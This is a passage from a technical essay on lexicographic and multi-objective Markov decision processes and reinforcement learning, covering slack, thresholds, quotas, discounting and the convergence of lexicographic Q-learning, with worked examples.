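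Cutland describes hyperfinite sets as useful for modelling large finite phenomena. By one of his theorems, an internal condition that holds for every positive infinitesimal x also holds for every positive real x below some threshold. For example, suppose each step has an independent probability x of failure. For every positive infinitesimal x, the probability of failure within 1/x steps (rounded down) is within 0.01 of 1 − 1/e, so the same is true for all small enough positive real x. The theorem does not give the threshold, but a direct calculation shows that 0.05 is small enough.

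*Infinite Lotteries, Spinners, Applicability of Hyperreals* (2021) makes a stronger case for treating hyperfinite models as models in their own right. It argues that some objections to hyperreal probabilities come from a hidden bias towards Archimedean models. It also answers the charge that nothing determines which infinitesimal an event's probability should be. The paper contends that theorems by Pruss that support this charge depend on external measures, and that internal hyperfinite measures are not underdetermined. For instance, in a fair lottery with H tickets, each ticket's probability is exactly 1/H.

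This defence fixes the probabilities once we have chosen H, but leaves the choice of H open. That choice can change what the robot should do. If Hε is 0.7, the drips' total penalty over H steps is 0.7, so the robot should not give up 1 unit of reward to stop them. Over 2H steps the total is 1.4, so it should. Both horizons are infinite, and "a very long time" could describe either. The designer of a particular machine has an actual number of steps and an actual penalty per step, and can multiply them.

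## When the best policy must change over time, remember or randomise

A discounted lexicographic problem with finitely many states, solved exactly, always has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. Theorem 7 of Shakerinava and colleagues extends this to levels with different discount factors. If a designer drops the discount at level 1, takes a weighted sum of the levels, permits some slack or sets a quota, the best policy may need to change over time, remember the past or randomise, and sometimes no best policy exists.

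### Waiting on the way to a goal

An earlier example had no optimal policy. Level 1 was the undiscounted probability of ever reaching a goal, and level 2 paid 1 for each step of waiting. If the discount factor at level 2 is now 0.9, waiting n steps and then going to the goal is worth

(1, 10 − 10 · 0.9^n).

Waiting for ever is worth (0, 10), so the best the agent can do is get close to (1, 10).

The two deterministic stationary policies don't get close. Going at once is worth (1, 0), and the alternative is to wait for ever. With a clock, the agent can wait 44 steps and then go, which is worth about (1, 9.90). With a coin, it can go with a small probability p at every step. It then reaches the goal with probability 1, and its level-2 value D satisfies D = (1 − p)(1 + 0.9D), so

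D = (1 − p)/(0.1 + 0.9p).

For p = 1/1000 this is also about 9.90, but the agent now waits 999 steps on average before it goes.

A policy that depends on a step count works only if the agent keeps counting and never restarts. An agent that replans at every step, and each time plans to wait 44 more steps, never reaches the goal. The randomised policy avoids this problem because it is the same at every step.

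With a deadline, an optimal policy exists again, but it depends on the time. If the agent has H steps, it should wait until the last step and then go. By transfer, the same policy is optimal for a hyperfinite H, and its level-2 value is then infinitely close to 10.

Discounting level 1 also restores an optimum, but with a large loss at level 2. With a discount factor of γ₁, going now is worth 1 at level 1 and going after one wait is worth γ₁. Strict priority then makes the agent go at once, even if γ₁ is 0.999999. In that case, it gives up almost 10 units at level 2 to avoid losing less than 0.00005 at level 1. A level-1 penalty for each step of waiting has the same effect. The existence theorem of Miura and colleagues requires such a penalty only at level 1, so lower levels can have loops with no penalty. This is convenient for a penalty such as one for hitting an object, which is zero in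 most states.

### Objectives about the whole run

Some objectives are events that either happen in a run or don't, such as reaching a place, avoiding one forever or visiting one again and again. *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2023) ranks such objectives in two-player, turn-based games. MDPs are the one-player case.

In one of their examples, the agent starts at p and can go to q or r. Its more important objective is to reach q, and its less important one is to reach r. It can return from r to p, but at q the opponent moves and can keep the game there for ever. The agent should therefore achieve the less important objective first, by visiting r, and then return to p and go to q. It has to take different actions on its two visits to p, so it must remember whether it has already been to r.

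Randomising is not quite enough if a room q with no exit replaces the opponent. Suppose the agent goes to r with probability x whenever it is at p. For any x below 1, it eventually reaches q, and it visits r with probability x, so the policy is worth (1, x). At x = 1, the agent goes back and forth between p and r for ever, and the value drops to (0, 1). The agent with memory gets (1, 1).

For n objectives of reaching or avoiding sets of states, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deterministic strategies are enough if they remember which targets the run has reached and which forbidden sets it has entered. These strategies need at most 2^n − 1 memory classes, one for each non-empty set of objectives that are still undecided, and some games need all of them.

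Unlike the waiting agent, an agent in these games always has an optimal strategy. A second visit to r adds nothing, whereas each further wait earned the waiting agent a little more. But the level-by-level procedure can fail in the same way in both problems. At p, the procedure permits going to r because the probability of reaching q stays at 1, but a policy that always goes to r never reaches q. Chatterjee and colleagues observe that a lower-priority safety objective can cause the same failure, because the agent may use permitted actions to stay in a safe region without reaching its more important target. They repair the procedure by converting safety objectives into objectives of reaching certain states, with each state weighted by the safety that the agent can achieve from it.

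Randomisation and memory are interchangeable when the objective is to visit places infinitely often. Suppose a robot patrols rooms A and B, which are connected by a corridor. Its first objective is to visit A infinitely often, and its second is to visit B infinitely often. A deterministic stationary policy chooses the same room every time the robot is in the corridor, so it can satisfy at most one objective. Alternating between the rooms satisfies both but needs one bit of memory. Tossing a coin in the corridor also satisfies both, without memory, because the robot then visits each room infinitely often with probability 1.

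Chatterjee and colleagues write such objectives as Streett conditions. A Streett condition is a list of pairs of sets (F, I), and a run satisfies it if, for each pair, it visits F only finitely often or visits I infinitely often. A pair where F contains every state and I is A requires infinitely many visits to A. A pair where F is the corridor and I is empty requires the robot to eventually stay out of the corridor.

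The algorithm first looks at end components, which are sets of states where the agent can remain forever and visit every state infinitely often. Inside an end component, the agent can satisfy a Streett condition either with probability 1 or not at all. The algorithm goes through the objectives in order of priority and keeps each one that is compatible with those it has already kept. Suppose the patrol robot can also stay in a room, and its objectives, in order, are to visit A infinitely often, eventually stay out of the corridor, and visit B infinitely often. The first two are compatible, because the robot can settle in A. The third conflicts with them, so the result is (1, 1, 0). If the last two objectives are swapped, the robot patrols both rooms forever and fails to avoid the corridor.

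A deterministic stationary policy is then enough to reach the best end component. The overall policy may therefore need memory or randomisation only inside the end components, provided that the state already records any progress relevant to the objectives. The whole calculation takes polynomial time.

### Two discount factors in one sum

We next replace the vector with a weighted sum, while each level keeps its own discount factor. Suppose level 1 has a discount factor of 0.9, level 2 has one of 0.99, and level 2 is multiplied by the real number ε = 10⁻⁶. A reward of 1 at step t then has weight 0.9ᵗ at level 1 and 10⁻⁶ × 0.99ᵗ at level 2.

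| Step t | Weight at level 1 | Weight at level 2 | Ratio of level 2 to level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00012 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.014 |
| 145 | 2.32 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.004 |
| 200 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 190 |

The ratio grows by a factor of 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 per step and passes 1 after log(10⁶)/log(1.1), or about 145, steps. Suppose a machine has a careful mode with no rewards or penalties and a fast mode that causes one unit of harm at level 1 and yields one unit of output at level 2. The best policy is to use the careful mode for the first 145 steps and the fast mode after that. A designer who tested the machine for a hundred steps would see it put safety first at every step.

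The switch also depends on which step the agent counts as step 0. If the agent makes a new plan at every step and counts the current step as step 0, it stays careful for ever instead of switching as it would under its original plan.

With vectors, there is no crossover. Using the fast mode at step t adds (−0.9^t, 0.99^t) to the total, which is always less than (0, 0) because its first entry is negative. More generally, a delay of t steps multiplies the first entry of every future by 0.9^t and the second by 0.99^t. Both factors are positive, so no comparison between futures changes, and the same stationary policy stays optimal. An infinitesimal ε gives the same result at every finite step, since 1.1^t never reaches 1/ε. On a hyperfinite horizon, there is again a crossover, at an infinite step.

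In the machine example, the time-dependent policy is only about 0.00002 better than always being careful. Other models show a larger difference. Suppose that at each step an agent can earn 2 on a short-term objective with a discount factor of 0.5, or 1 on a long-term objective with a discount factor of 0.9, and that it maximises the sum. Always choosing the short-term reward gives 4, and always choosing the long-term one gives 10. Any fixed random mixture of the two gives something in between. But taking the short-term reward twice and then the long-term one for ever gives

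2 + 1 + 0.81 · 10 = 11.1.

No stationary policy, randomised or not, comes within 1 of this. Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz developed the theory of such sums. Their *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that a finite model may have no nearly optimal stationary policy, but always has an optimal policy that is stationary from some step onwards.

Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, explains how to find that step. First, treat the time as part of the state. The sum then becomes an ordinary discounted reward that depends on the time, so some deterministic policy based on the current state and the time is optimal. Let β₁ be the largest discount factor and β₂ the other. For the objective with β₁, let m be the smallest positive shortfall of any action's bracket from the optimal value. For the other objective, let D be the largest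 difference between the best and worst achievable values from the same state. An action at step n that is not optimal for the first of these objectives loses at least β₁^n m there and can gain at most β₂^n D on the other. So it is never worth taking once

(β₂/β₁)^n D < m.

In the example with the value of 11.1, m = 1 and D = 4, so the inequality first holds at n = 3, while the actual switch comes at step 2. For the machine, m = 10⁻⁶ and D = 10, which gives n = 170, while the actual switch comes at step 145. A planner can use the bound to fix the policy from step n onwards and then work backwards through the earlier steps.

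From then on, only actions that are optimal for the objective with the largest discount factor are allowed, and the other objectives only break ties. This is the level-by-level procedure again, but with the objectives ranked by discount factor, largest first. Any finite weights the designer chose affect only the early steps. In the machine example, the ranking reverses. If safety instead had a discount factor of 0.99 and output had 0.9, the priority of safety would strengthen with time.

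The bound requires finitely many states and actions, since otherwise the shortfalls may have no smallest positive value. Ties also matter. Carmon considers removing a tie by lowering β₁ slightly, but as the change gets smaller, m shrinks too, and the step at which the policy settles grows without limit. He also gives an example with a non-exponential, steadily decreasing discount function in which no optimal policy ever becomes stationary.

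Adding a discounted reward to a long-run average can leave no optimum at all, as Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, note in a survey of these problems. For example, suppose a firm earns 1 per step. At any step it can forgo that step's earnings and pay 20 for an upgrade, which raises its earnings to 2 per step from the next step on. It maximises the sum of its average earnings and its discounted earnings, with γ = 0.9. Without the upgrade, the total is 1 + 10 = 11. With an upgrade at step n, it is

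2 + 10(1 − 0.9^n) − 2 · 0.9^n = 12 − 12 · 0.9^n.

Any delay of at least 24 steps is better than never upgrading, and a longer delay is even better. A firm that upgrades with probability 1/1000 at each step gets about 11.88, more than either deterministic stationary policy. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* proves that randomised stationary policies can outperform deterministic ones in such problems, and that time-dependent policies can do better still. It also gives an algorithm that comes as close to the best value as desired.

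### Lexicographic value iteration with slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, soften strict priority by letting the designer specify a slack for each level. Write Δ for the total discounted loss that the designer permits at level 1. Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, then works as follows:

1. Run ordinary value iteration on the level-1 rewards until the values have nearly converged.
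2. In each state, keep every action whose level-1 bracket is within η of the largest one, where η = (1 − γ)Δ.
3. Run value iteration on the level-2 rewards with the kept actions, and continue in the same way.

Without slack, this is the level-by-level procedure, with value iteration in place of an exact solution.

The choice of η keeps the total loss within Δ. By the earlier formula for the loss from discarded actions, a policy's level-1 loss is Σ γ^t E[g(s_t, a_t)], where g is the shortfall of each chosen action. If no shortfall exceeds η, the loss from any starting state is at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = Δ. In the leaking plant example, running at full speed had a shortfall of 0.001 with γ = 1/2, so the designer would have to set Δ to at least 0.002 to permit it.

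Wray and colleagues prove that value iteration at each level is a contraction and converges to a unique limit, provided the levels above have already converged. Their algorithm stops each level when successive values differ by less than a threshold, so the levels above have converged only approximately. With no slack, small errors in the level 1 values can make the algorithm discard a tied action, as in the earlier example with actions a and b.

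Positive slack prevents that mistake, because after enough rounds the error is smaller than η and the algorithm keeps all tied actions. But it moves the discontinuity from a shortfall of 0 to a shortfall of η, where an arbitrarily small error can still change whether the algorithm keeps an action. This is usually an improvement, since exact ties are common in problems with ranked objectives and a shortfall of exactly η would be a coincidence.

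In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein extend the method to agents that can't observe their state directly. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use slack to limit the side effects of an agent whose model of the world is incomplete. The agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback and gives priority to its assigned task. The slack determines how much task performance the agent can give up to avoid side effects. With no slack, the penalty would only break ties between equally good ways of doing the task.

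### When the order depends on the state

Wray and colleagues also allow different rankings in different states. In their main example, a car can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the route planner gives top priority to roads suitable for autonomous driving, with no slack. If the driver is alert, travel time comes first. Their algorithm groups states by ranking and updates each group while holding the values of the others fixed.

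This can go wrong when the groups depend on each other. Let γ = 1/2, and suppose that objective 1 has priority in state A and objective 2 in state B, with these rewards:

| State | Action | Reward (objective 1, objective 2) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | (1, 0) | A |
| A | leave | (0, 4) | B |
| B | stay | (3, 1) | B |
| B | leave | (0, 0) | A |

If the agent will stay at B, leaving A is better for objective 1, because it is worth ½ · 6 = 3 compared with 2 for staying. But if the agent will leave A, leaving B is better for objective 2, because going back and forth is worth 8/3 from B compared with 2 for staying. If the agent will leave B, staying at A is better, because going back and forth earns nothing on objective 1. And if the agent will stay at A, it should also stay at B, which makes leaving A better again. Each of the four deterministic stationary policies therefore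 conflicts with the ranking in one of the two states.

Starting from zero, the algorithm selects (stay, stay), (leave, stay), (leave, leave) and (stay, leave) for A and B in successive rounds, then repeats this cycle forever, so the outer loop never converges even though each inner calculation does.

Wray and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call "proper partitions". It requires the group with the largest error to converge first and then remain fixed, which can happen if one group contains the goal and the other only leads to it. Under this assumption, they prove that the whole algorithm converges and that the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game with one player for each group, so no group can do better by changing only its own actions. Some assumption is necessary because the game corresponding to the example with A and B has no equilibrium in which neither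 player randomises.

### Local slack and total slack

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein raised a different objection to lexicographic value iteration in 2015. According to Miura and colleagues, they showed that its policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack. This happens because the algorithm spreads the slack evenly over all steps. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the total slack is Δ = 1, so the slack per step is η = 0.1. The agent's only choice is whether to accept a loss of 0.5 at level 1 in return for a gain of M at level 2 at the first step. The loss is within the total slack but exceeds the slack per step, so the algorithm discards the action and forgoes M, however large it is.

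Raising η to Δ would permit the trade, but it would also permit a loss of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. The same can happen if the agent replans at every step with the full total slack. To stay within a total, the agent must commit to its original plan or remember how much slack it has used.

Pineda and colleagues proposed solving the problem as a series of constrained ones, and Miura and colleagues set out the method for costs. The method first finds the lowest possible level-1 cost from the starting state and adds the slack to get a limit. It then minimises the level-2 cost among policies within that limit, adds the level-2 slack to get a second limit, and goes on to level 3 with both limits in place. The limits now apply only to the expected total cost from the starting state, so the agent can use the slack wherever it helps most.

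Each step of the method is a linear program. Its unknowns are x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. They must be non-negative, and the agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and at the goal. The expected cost at level i is Σ x(s, a) C_i(s, a), where C_i(s, a) is the cost of the action at that level, so the cost limits are also linear in x. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a') over all actions a' in that state.

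Without cost limits, some deterministic policy is always optimal. With a limit, a randomised policy can be better than every deterministic policy that meets it, as a small example by Miura and colleagues shows. Two roads lead to the goal, one with costs (0, 1) at levels 1 and 2 and the other with costs (1, 0). The lowest possible level-1 cost is 0, so a slack of 0.3 limits the expected level-1 cost to 0.3. The agent can therefore take the second road with probability 0.3, which gives expected costs of (0.3, 0.7). The only deterministic policy within the limit always takes the first road and has a level-2 cost of 1.0. An algorithm that considers only deterministic policies, such as lexicographic value iteration, can't find the better solution.

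The limit applies to the average level-1 cost. Three trips in ten have a level-1 cost of 1, and the rest have none. If that cost represents an injury, the designer has accepted a 30 percent chance of injury, which may not be what they meant by "a slack of 0.3".

When the same choice comes up at every step, a deterministic policy that depends on the time step can replace a randomised one. Suppose that γ = 1/2 and that each use of a shortcut lowers the reward by 1 at level 1 and raises it by 1 at level 2. Taking the shortcut at every step loses 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 at level 1. With a total slack of 2/3, a stationary policy can take the shortcut with probability 1/3 at every step, since ⅓ · 2 = 2/3. A deterministic policy can take it at every second step, starting with the second, because ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … is also 2/3. Both policies gain 2/3 at level 2. The only deterministic stationary policy within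 the slack never takes the shortcut.

A designer may still prefer a deterministic policy because it is easier to interpret. But Pineda and colleagues proved that finding the best deterministic policy within the slack is NP-hard. The linear programs for random policies can be solved in polynomial time, but they cover the whole state space. Miura and colleagues therefore use a heuristic search that expands only the states that might matter. It finds the level-1 optimum to within a small error, which can leave that much of the slack unused. In their experiments, the error did not change the resulting values.

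Slack can also be combined with different discount factors for different objectives. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if any policy satisfies the limits, some optimal policy randomises and depends on time at first, then becomes deterministic and stationary. To randomise, it needs at most as many extra actions in total as there are limits. With one limit, as in the two-road example, the agent needs to mix at most two actions, in one state at one time step.

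### Quotas and accumulated reward

A designer may care about meeting a quota rather than maximising a total. Once a factory has met its orders, for example, further output may matter less than saving energy. The right action then depends on what the agent has already earned, even if the factory's state is the same.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) studies agents that maximise the expected value of some function W of their total reward vector. One choice of W is the geometric mean, which favours balance between objectives. In one example, a taxi serves two neighbourhoods and starts in the first with three time steps left. It can give three rides there, for a total of (3, 0), give one ride there, drive across and give one ride in the second, for (1, 1), or drive across at once and give two rides, for (0, 2). The geometric mean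 is 1 for the balanced plan and 0 for the others. The balanced plan requires the taxi to give a ride in the first neighbourhood and then leave, so its action there has to change.

Future rewards can't be judged without past rewards either. If the agent compares products, a future worth (1, 1) is better than one worth (10, 0). But if it has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second future is better.

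Peng and colleagues solve this by including the accumulated reward R and the number of remaining steps t in the value function. For a total horizon of T steps, their Bellman equation is

V(s, R, t) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1),

with V(s, R, 0) = W(R) at the end. The reward no longer appears outside V, because the agent adds it to R and evaluates the total only when the run is over. With R and t counted as part of the state, the best action depends only on the state again.

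The same recursion works for lexicographic quotas if we take the maximum lexicographically, because the expectation of a vector is taken entry by entry and a better continuation never makes a plan worse. Suppose a machine has three steps. At each step it can work, which produces a unit with probability 1/2, or rest, which saves one unit of energy. Level 1 is the probability of producing at least one unit, and level 2 is the expected energy saved. The table shows the future values, which count only energy still to be saved.

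| Steps left | Unit already produced | No unit yet, work now | No unit yet, rest now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (3/4, 1/2) | (1/2, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (7/8, 5/4) | (3/4, 3/2) |

For example, the entry (7/8, 5/4) is the average of (1, 2) if the first attempt succeeds and (3/4, 1/2) if it fails. The machine should work until its first success and then rest. A machine with only a clock would have to work at all three steps to reach the same 7/8, so it would save no energy.

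In this example the agent only has to remember whether it has produced a unit. In general, R can take a huge number of values, especially with discounting, so Peng and colleagues round each entry down to a multiple of some small number α. This avoids considering the possibly exponential number of histories. Their bound on the resulting error requires W to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the total changes W only slightly. A hard quota is not smooth. With α = 0.3, a total of exactly 1 becomes 0.9, so an agent that has met a quota of 1 appears to have missed it. Under a lexicographic order, such an error at level 1 outweighs everything at level 2. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) investigates shortcomings of learning algorithms that use thresholds.

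If the quota applied to expected output rather than to each run, the three-step machine could meet a quota of 1 by working twice and resting once, regardless of what happened, but it would produce nothing in a quarter of all runs. An average quota of 0.8 would require the best policy to randomise, because one attempt yields too little on average and two yield more than necessary. With a quota for each run, the recursion always has a best action that isn't random for each combination of state, accumulated reward and time, so the agent needs memory but doesn't need to randomise.

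## Lexicographic Q-learning

The methods so far need the transition probabilities and the expected rewards. Q-learning works without them. It estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, which is the bracket in the Bellman equation. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for every state and action. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

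Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards the new sample. Rewards and next states can be random, so α shrinks over time and the estimate averages many samples. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random so that it keeps testing the others.

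### One table for each level

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give the agent a separate table Q_i for each level i and a tolerance τ within which it treats two estimates as tied. In each state s, the agent starts with the set A₀(s) of all actions. It keeps those whose level-1 estimate is within τ of the best, which gives A₁(s). From these it keeps the actions whose level-2 estimate is within τ of the best among them, which gives A₂(s), and so on.

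After each step, the agent updates every table. The rule for level i is

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α [ r_i + γ_i max Q_i(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum now runs only over the actions a′ in A_(i−1)(s′). At level 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. At level 2, the agent counts on a future reward only if it can get it with actions that look optimal at level 1. (The main text of the paper defines the set at the current state s, but the supplementary material has s′, which is correct.)

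With a small exploration probability, the agent picks at random from all actions. Otherwise, it picks at random from those that survive every level. The exploration probability must fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite.

### Two updates by hand

In the plant example from the level-by-level procedure, an operator can patch an old plant for a reward of (0, 0), which leaves it leaking. A leaking plant runs either at normal speed for (−1, 1) or at full speed for (−1.001, 100), and γ = 1/2. Suppose the operator has to learn the values, with α = 1/2 and τ = 0.0005, and has reached the estimates in the second column.

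| State, action | Before | After patching | After a step at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| old, patch | (−0.9, 0.8) | (−0.925, 0.85) | (−0.925, 0.85) |
| leaking, normal speed | (−1.9, 1.8) | (−1.9, 1.8) | (−1.925, 1.85) |
| leaking, full speed | (−1.92, 120) | (−1.92, 120) | (−1.92, 120) |

The operator first patches the old plant. In the leaking state, the best level-1 estimate is −1.9, so the new level-1 estimate for patching is

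½ · (−0.9) + ½ · (0 + ½ · (−1.9)) = −0.925.

Full speed is 0.02 worse than normal speed at level 1, which is more than τ, so the level-2 maximum includes only normal speed. The new level-2 estimate is ½ · 0.8 + ½ · (½ · 1.8) = 0.85. With an unrestricted maximum, it would have been 30.4.

The operator then runs the leaking plant at normal speed. At level 1 the sample is −1 + ½ · (−1.9) = −1.95, which lowers the estimate to −1.925. At level 2 the sample is 1 + ½ · 1.8 = 1.9, which raises the estimate to 1.85.

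The level-1 estimate for full speed is now 0.005 higher than the one for normal speed. If the operator patched another old plant at this point, the level-2 maximum would cover only full speed, and the level-2 estimate for patching would jump from 0.85 to about 30.4, although its true value is 1. Later updates correct the mistake, because the level-1 estimate for full speed falls towards −2.001 as the operator tries it, while the one for normal speed approaches −2. The level-2 estimates can be badly wrong until the errors in the level-1 estimates are less than 0.001.

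### The convergence theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove that the learner converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Either every level has a discount factor below 1, or every policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1.
4. For each state and action, the learning rates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.
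5. The tolerance τ is positive and smaller than the smallest gap |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a′)| between the true values of two different actions, over all levels and states.

A learning rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets condition 4, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite while the sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is finite. The condition also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the harmful ones. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during learning. In the plant example, an operator could meet this condition only by repeatedly starting over with an old plant, because a clean or leaking plant stays as it is.

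Read literally, condition 5 excludes the problems for which designers use lexicographic rewards. Flushing and patching the old plant both have level-1 value −1, so the smallest gap is 0, and no positive τ is smaller than 0. The condition makes sense if the minimum covers only pairs of actions with different values. In the plant, the smallest such gap is 0.001, between the two speeds.

The proof works with this reading. Let g be the smallest gap between different values, and let τ lie between 0 and g. Suppose every level-1 estimate is within e of the true value. Then the estimates for actions tied for best differ by at most 2e, while the estimate for any worse action is at least g − 2e below the highest estimate. Once 2e is smaller than both τ and g − τ, the agent keeps exactly the tied actions. For the plant with τ = 0.0005, this happens when all level-1 errors are below 0.00025.

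The rest of the proof is an induction over levels. Level 1 is ordinary Q-learning, so its estimates converge whatever the other tables contain, and from some step onwards the sets A₁(s) are correct and stop changing. After that step, the level-2 updates are ordinary Q-learning in a smaller MDP that contains only the tied actions. Q-learning converges from any starting estimates, so earlier mistakes such as the jump to 30.4 do not affect the limit. The sets A₂(s) then eventually become correct too, and the same argument applies to the next level. The algorithm is therefore the level-by-level procedure with all levels running at once, except that the estimates at lower levels are unreliable until the higher levels have settled.

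Skalse and colleagues also state the theorem for SARSA, which replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, and Expected SARSA, which uses the average over the actions it might take. The theorem is false as stated for these rules. Let γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.2, and suppose the agent can stay for a reward of (1, 0) or leave for (9.5, 10), which ends the run. Always staying is worth (10, 0), so it is the best policy, and its lead of 0.5 at level 1 is larger than τ. But if the agent normally leaves, these rules value staying once more at 1 + 0.9 · 9.5 = 9.55 at level 1 and 0.9 · 10 = 9 at level 2. The agent treats 9.55 and 9.5 as tied at level 1 and leaves because 10 is more than 9 at level 2. Further experience confirms these estimates, so the agent keeps leaving.

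The proof assumes that the agent's next action is the best one at each level, but it may be up to τ worse than the best. A tolerance below 0.05 would solve the problem in this example. Lexicographic Q-learning doesn't have this problem, because its level-1 maximum is taken over all actions, regardless of what the agent will do, so the estimate for staying rises to 10.

### Choosing the tolerance

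A designer rarely knows the smallest gap in advance, but can let τ shrink to zero so that it eventually falls below any gap. Skalse and colleagues point out that this can fail if τ shrinks faster than the estimates converge, because the agent may then permanently exclude a tied action.

The example on which value iteration failed shows how. Action a gives (0, 1) and leads to a state L that pays (1, 0) for ever, while b gives (1, 0) and ends the process. With γ = 1/2 they tie at level 1, and a is better at level 2. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 1/n on the nth visit. The nth visit to L then multiplies the error in its level-1 estimate by 1 − 1/(2n), so the error falls from 2 to 1, 0.75 and 0.625, and is about 2/√(πn) after n visits. The estimate for a averages past values of half L's estimate, so it is too low by at least half of L's current error, or about 0.56/√n.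 The estimate for b is exactly 1 after the first try. With a tolerance of 1/n, the agent excludes a from the fourth visit to L onwards and never readmits it.

Skalse and colleagues expect the method to converge if τ shrinks slowly enough, but they don't prove it. τ may have to shrink very slowly, because for a general discount factor γ the error at L shrinks like n^(−δ), where δ = 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, halving the error takes 2^100 times as many visits. Learning rates that fall more slowly, such as n^(−0.6), also satisfy condition 4 and reduce the error much faster.

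If τ stays fixed but is larger than the smallest gap, Skalse and colleagues show that, in the limit, the policy's value at each of the first two levels is at most τ/(1 − γ) below that of a lexicographically optimal policy. At level 1, every action the agent takes is within τ of the best, so the earlier argument about slack per step gives this bound. At level 2, the tolerance can only add actions to those that are optimal at level 1. The best level-2 value with the larger set is therefore at least as high, and the agent again loses at most τ per step. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 100τ.

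In the plant, a tolerance of 0.01 keeps full speed as an allowed action. The operator then patches the old plant and runs it at full speed, for a total of (−1.001, 100) instead of (−1, 2). The level-1 loss of 0.001 is well within the bound of 0.02.

The bound does not extend to level 3, because an action that the agent wrongly keeps at level 1 can eliminate the right action at level 2. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the agent chooses once between (1, 0, 100) and (0.95, 1, 0). The lexicographic order prefers the first option, but the agent treats 1 and 0.95 as tied and chooses the second for its higher level-2 value. It gains 1 at level 2 but loses 100 at level 3, and this loss has no upper limit because any larger number could replace the 100.

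The tolerance can also be a proportion of the best estimate, which helps when the designer doesn't know the scale of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues do this in their experiments. But if level 1 contains only penalties and the agent can avoid all harm, the best value is 0, so a proportional tolerance shrinks to zero in the states where the agent most needs it to recognise ties.

### Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári's algorithm

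Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) had already proposed a lexicographic form of Q-learning in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They considered it most useful for choosing between several optimal solutions by a further criterion. They also warned that the analysis needs special care because it involves both pointwise convergence and the order topology. These are closely related to the coefficientwise and order convergence that gave different results for value iteration.

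According to Skalse and colleagues, the 1998 algorithm is equivalent to theirs with τ = 0 and was published without a proof that it converges to the desired policy. In the example with L, an agent with no tolerance never accepts a as tied, because the estimate for a stays below 1. Similarly, when rewards are random, the estimates for two tied actions are almost never exactly equal, so chance decides which one is ahead at level 1, and level 2 has no influence.

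### Thresholds and the Bellman equation

Gábor and colleagues also allowed thresholds, so that any level-1 value above some number c counts as good enough. Their update caps each estimate at c. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as an approximation. It can be poor when there are intermediate rewards. Suppose c = 5, γ = 0.9, and an action has a penalty of 4 and leads to a state worth 10. Its true value is 0.9 · 10 − 4 = 5, which meets the threshold. But the table stores 5 for the next state, so the update gives 0.9 · 5 − 4 = 0.5. Li and Czarnecki instead learn the full values and allow some slack when the agent chooses an action.

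*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) explains why this doesn't solve the problem. The level-1 update uses the highest estimated action value in the next state, which is correct only if the agent then takes an action with that value. It does when level 2 only breaks exact ties, but with a threshold or slack it may take an action that is worse at level 1, though still good enough, because it is better at level 2. The level-1 table then contains the values of a policy the agent does not follow, and the Bellman equation no longer holds.

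They illustrate this with a small maze. The goal is two squares above the start, with a bad tile in between, and a safe detour to the right takes four moves instead of two. Level 1 gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and level 2 penalises bad tiles. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 at level 1 and the detour 0.9³ = 0.729, so the agent needs a slack of at least 0.171 to take the detour. On the last square before the goal, entering the goal is worth 1, and bumping into the wall first is worth 0.9. The same slack therefore permits bumping into the wall, which level 2 doesn't penalise. An agent that chooses randomly between equal actions will reach the goal late, and one that always resolves them in the same way may never reach it. A single slack value works for both squares only if

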